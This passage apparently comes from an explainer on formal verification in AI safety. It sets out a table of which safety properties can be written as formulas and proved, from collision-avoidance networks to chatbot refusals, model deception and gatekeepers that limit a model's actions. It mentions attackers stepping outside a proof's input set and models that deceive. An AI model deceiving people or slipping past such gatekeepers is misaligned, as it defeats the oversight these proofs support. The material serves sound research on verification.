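Even a proof that no violation exists covers only the allowed set of inputs, and an attacker can go outside that set, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

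### Which safety properties have a formula

The properties in the table run roughly from the easiest to write down to the hardest.

| Property | Can we write it down? | Input set | What researchers have shown | Suitable framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision-avoidance network never gives a particular bad advisory | Yes | A region with five inputs | Proofs for small networks | Feasibility |
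| A controlled system stays in a safe region | Yes, given equations for the system | A range of physical states | Proofs for small controllers in simulation | Optimization, because the margin must cover modelling errors |
| Small pixel changes do not alter an image's label | Yes | A small region around each image, often with thousands of inputs | Proofs for many images and networks with millions of parameters | Feasibility, or the smallest perturbation for comparing models |
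| Small changes to a text's embeddings do not alter a language model's next token | Yes | A small region around one text | Proofs for parts of GPT-2, but only estimates for the whole model | Feasibility |
| A model acts only from an approved list | Yes | Every action the model could propose | A small gatekeeper can enforce it for any model | Feasibility, applied to the gatekeeper |
| Code written by a model meets its specification | Yes, if people can specify the task | Every input the program accepts | Proofs for many programming tasks | Feasibility |
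| A network approves two groups at similar rates | Yes, given a distribution of applicants | All applicants, weighted by probability | Proved bounds on benchmark networks | Bounds on probability |
| A language model almost never produces a particular token | Yes, given a distribution of texts | Too many texts to try | Estimates for models with up to four layers | Estimated probability, with no protection against attackers |
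| A chatbot refuses dangerous requests | Only through a judge | Every possible conversation | No proof for a complete chatbot | Optimization, but only to find examples for people to inspect |
| A model does not deceive | No, without a reliable way to identify its beliefs | Conversations and the model's beliefs | No proof | None yet |
| An AI system causes no harm | Only for specified harms in a world model | Every situation the world model covers | Proofs of specific limits in narrow systems | Optimization or probability bounds within the world model |
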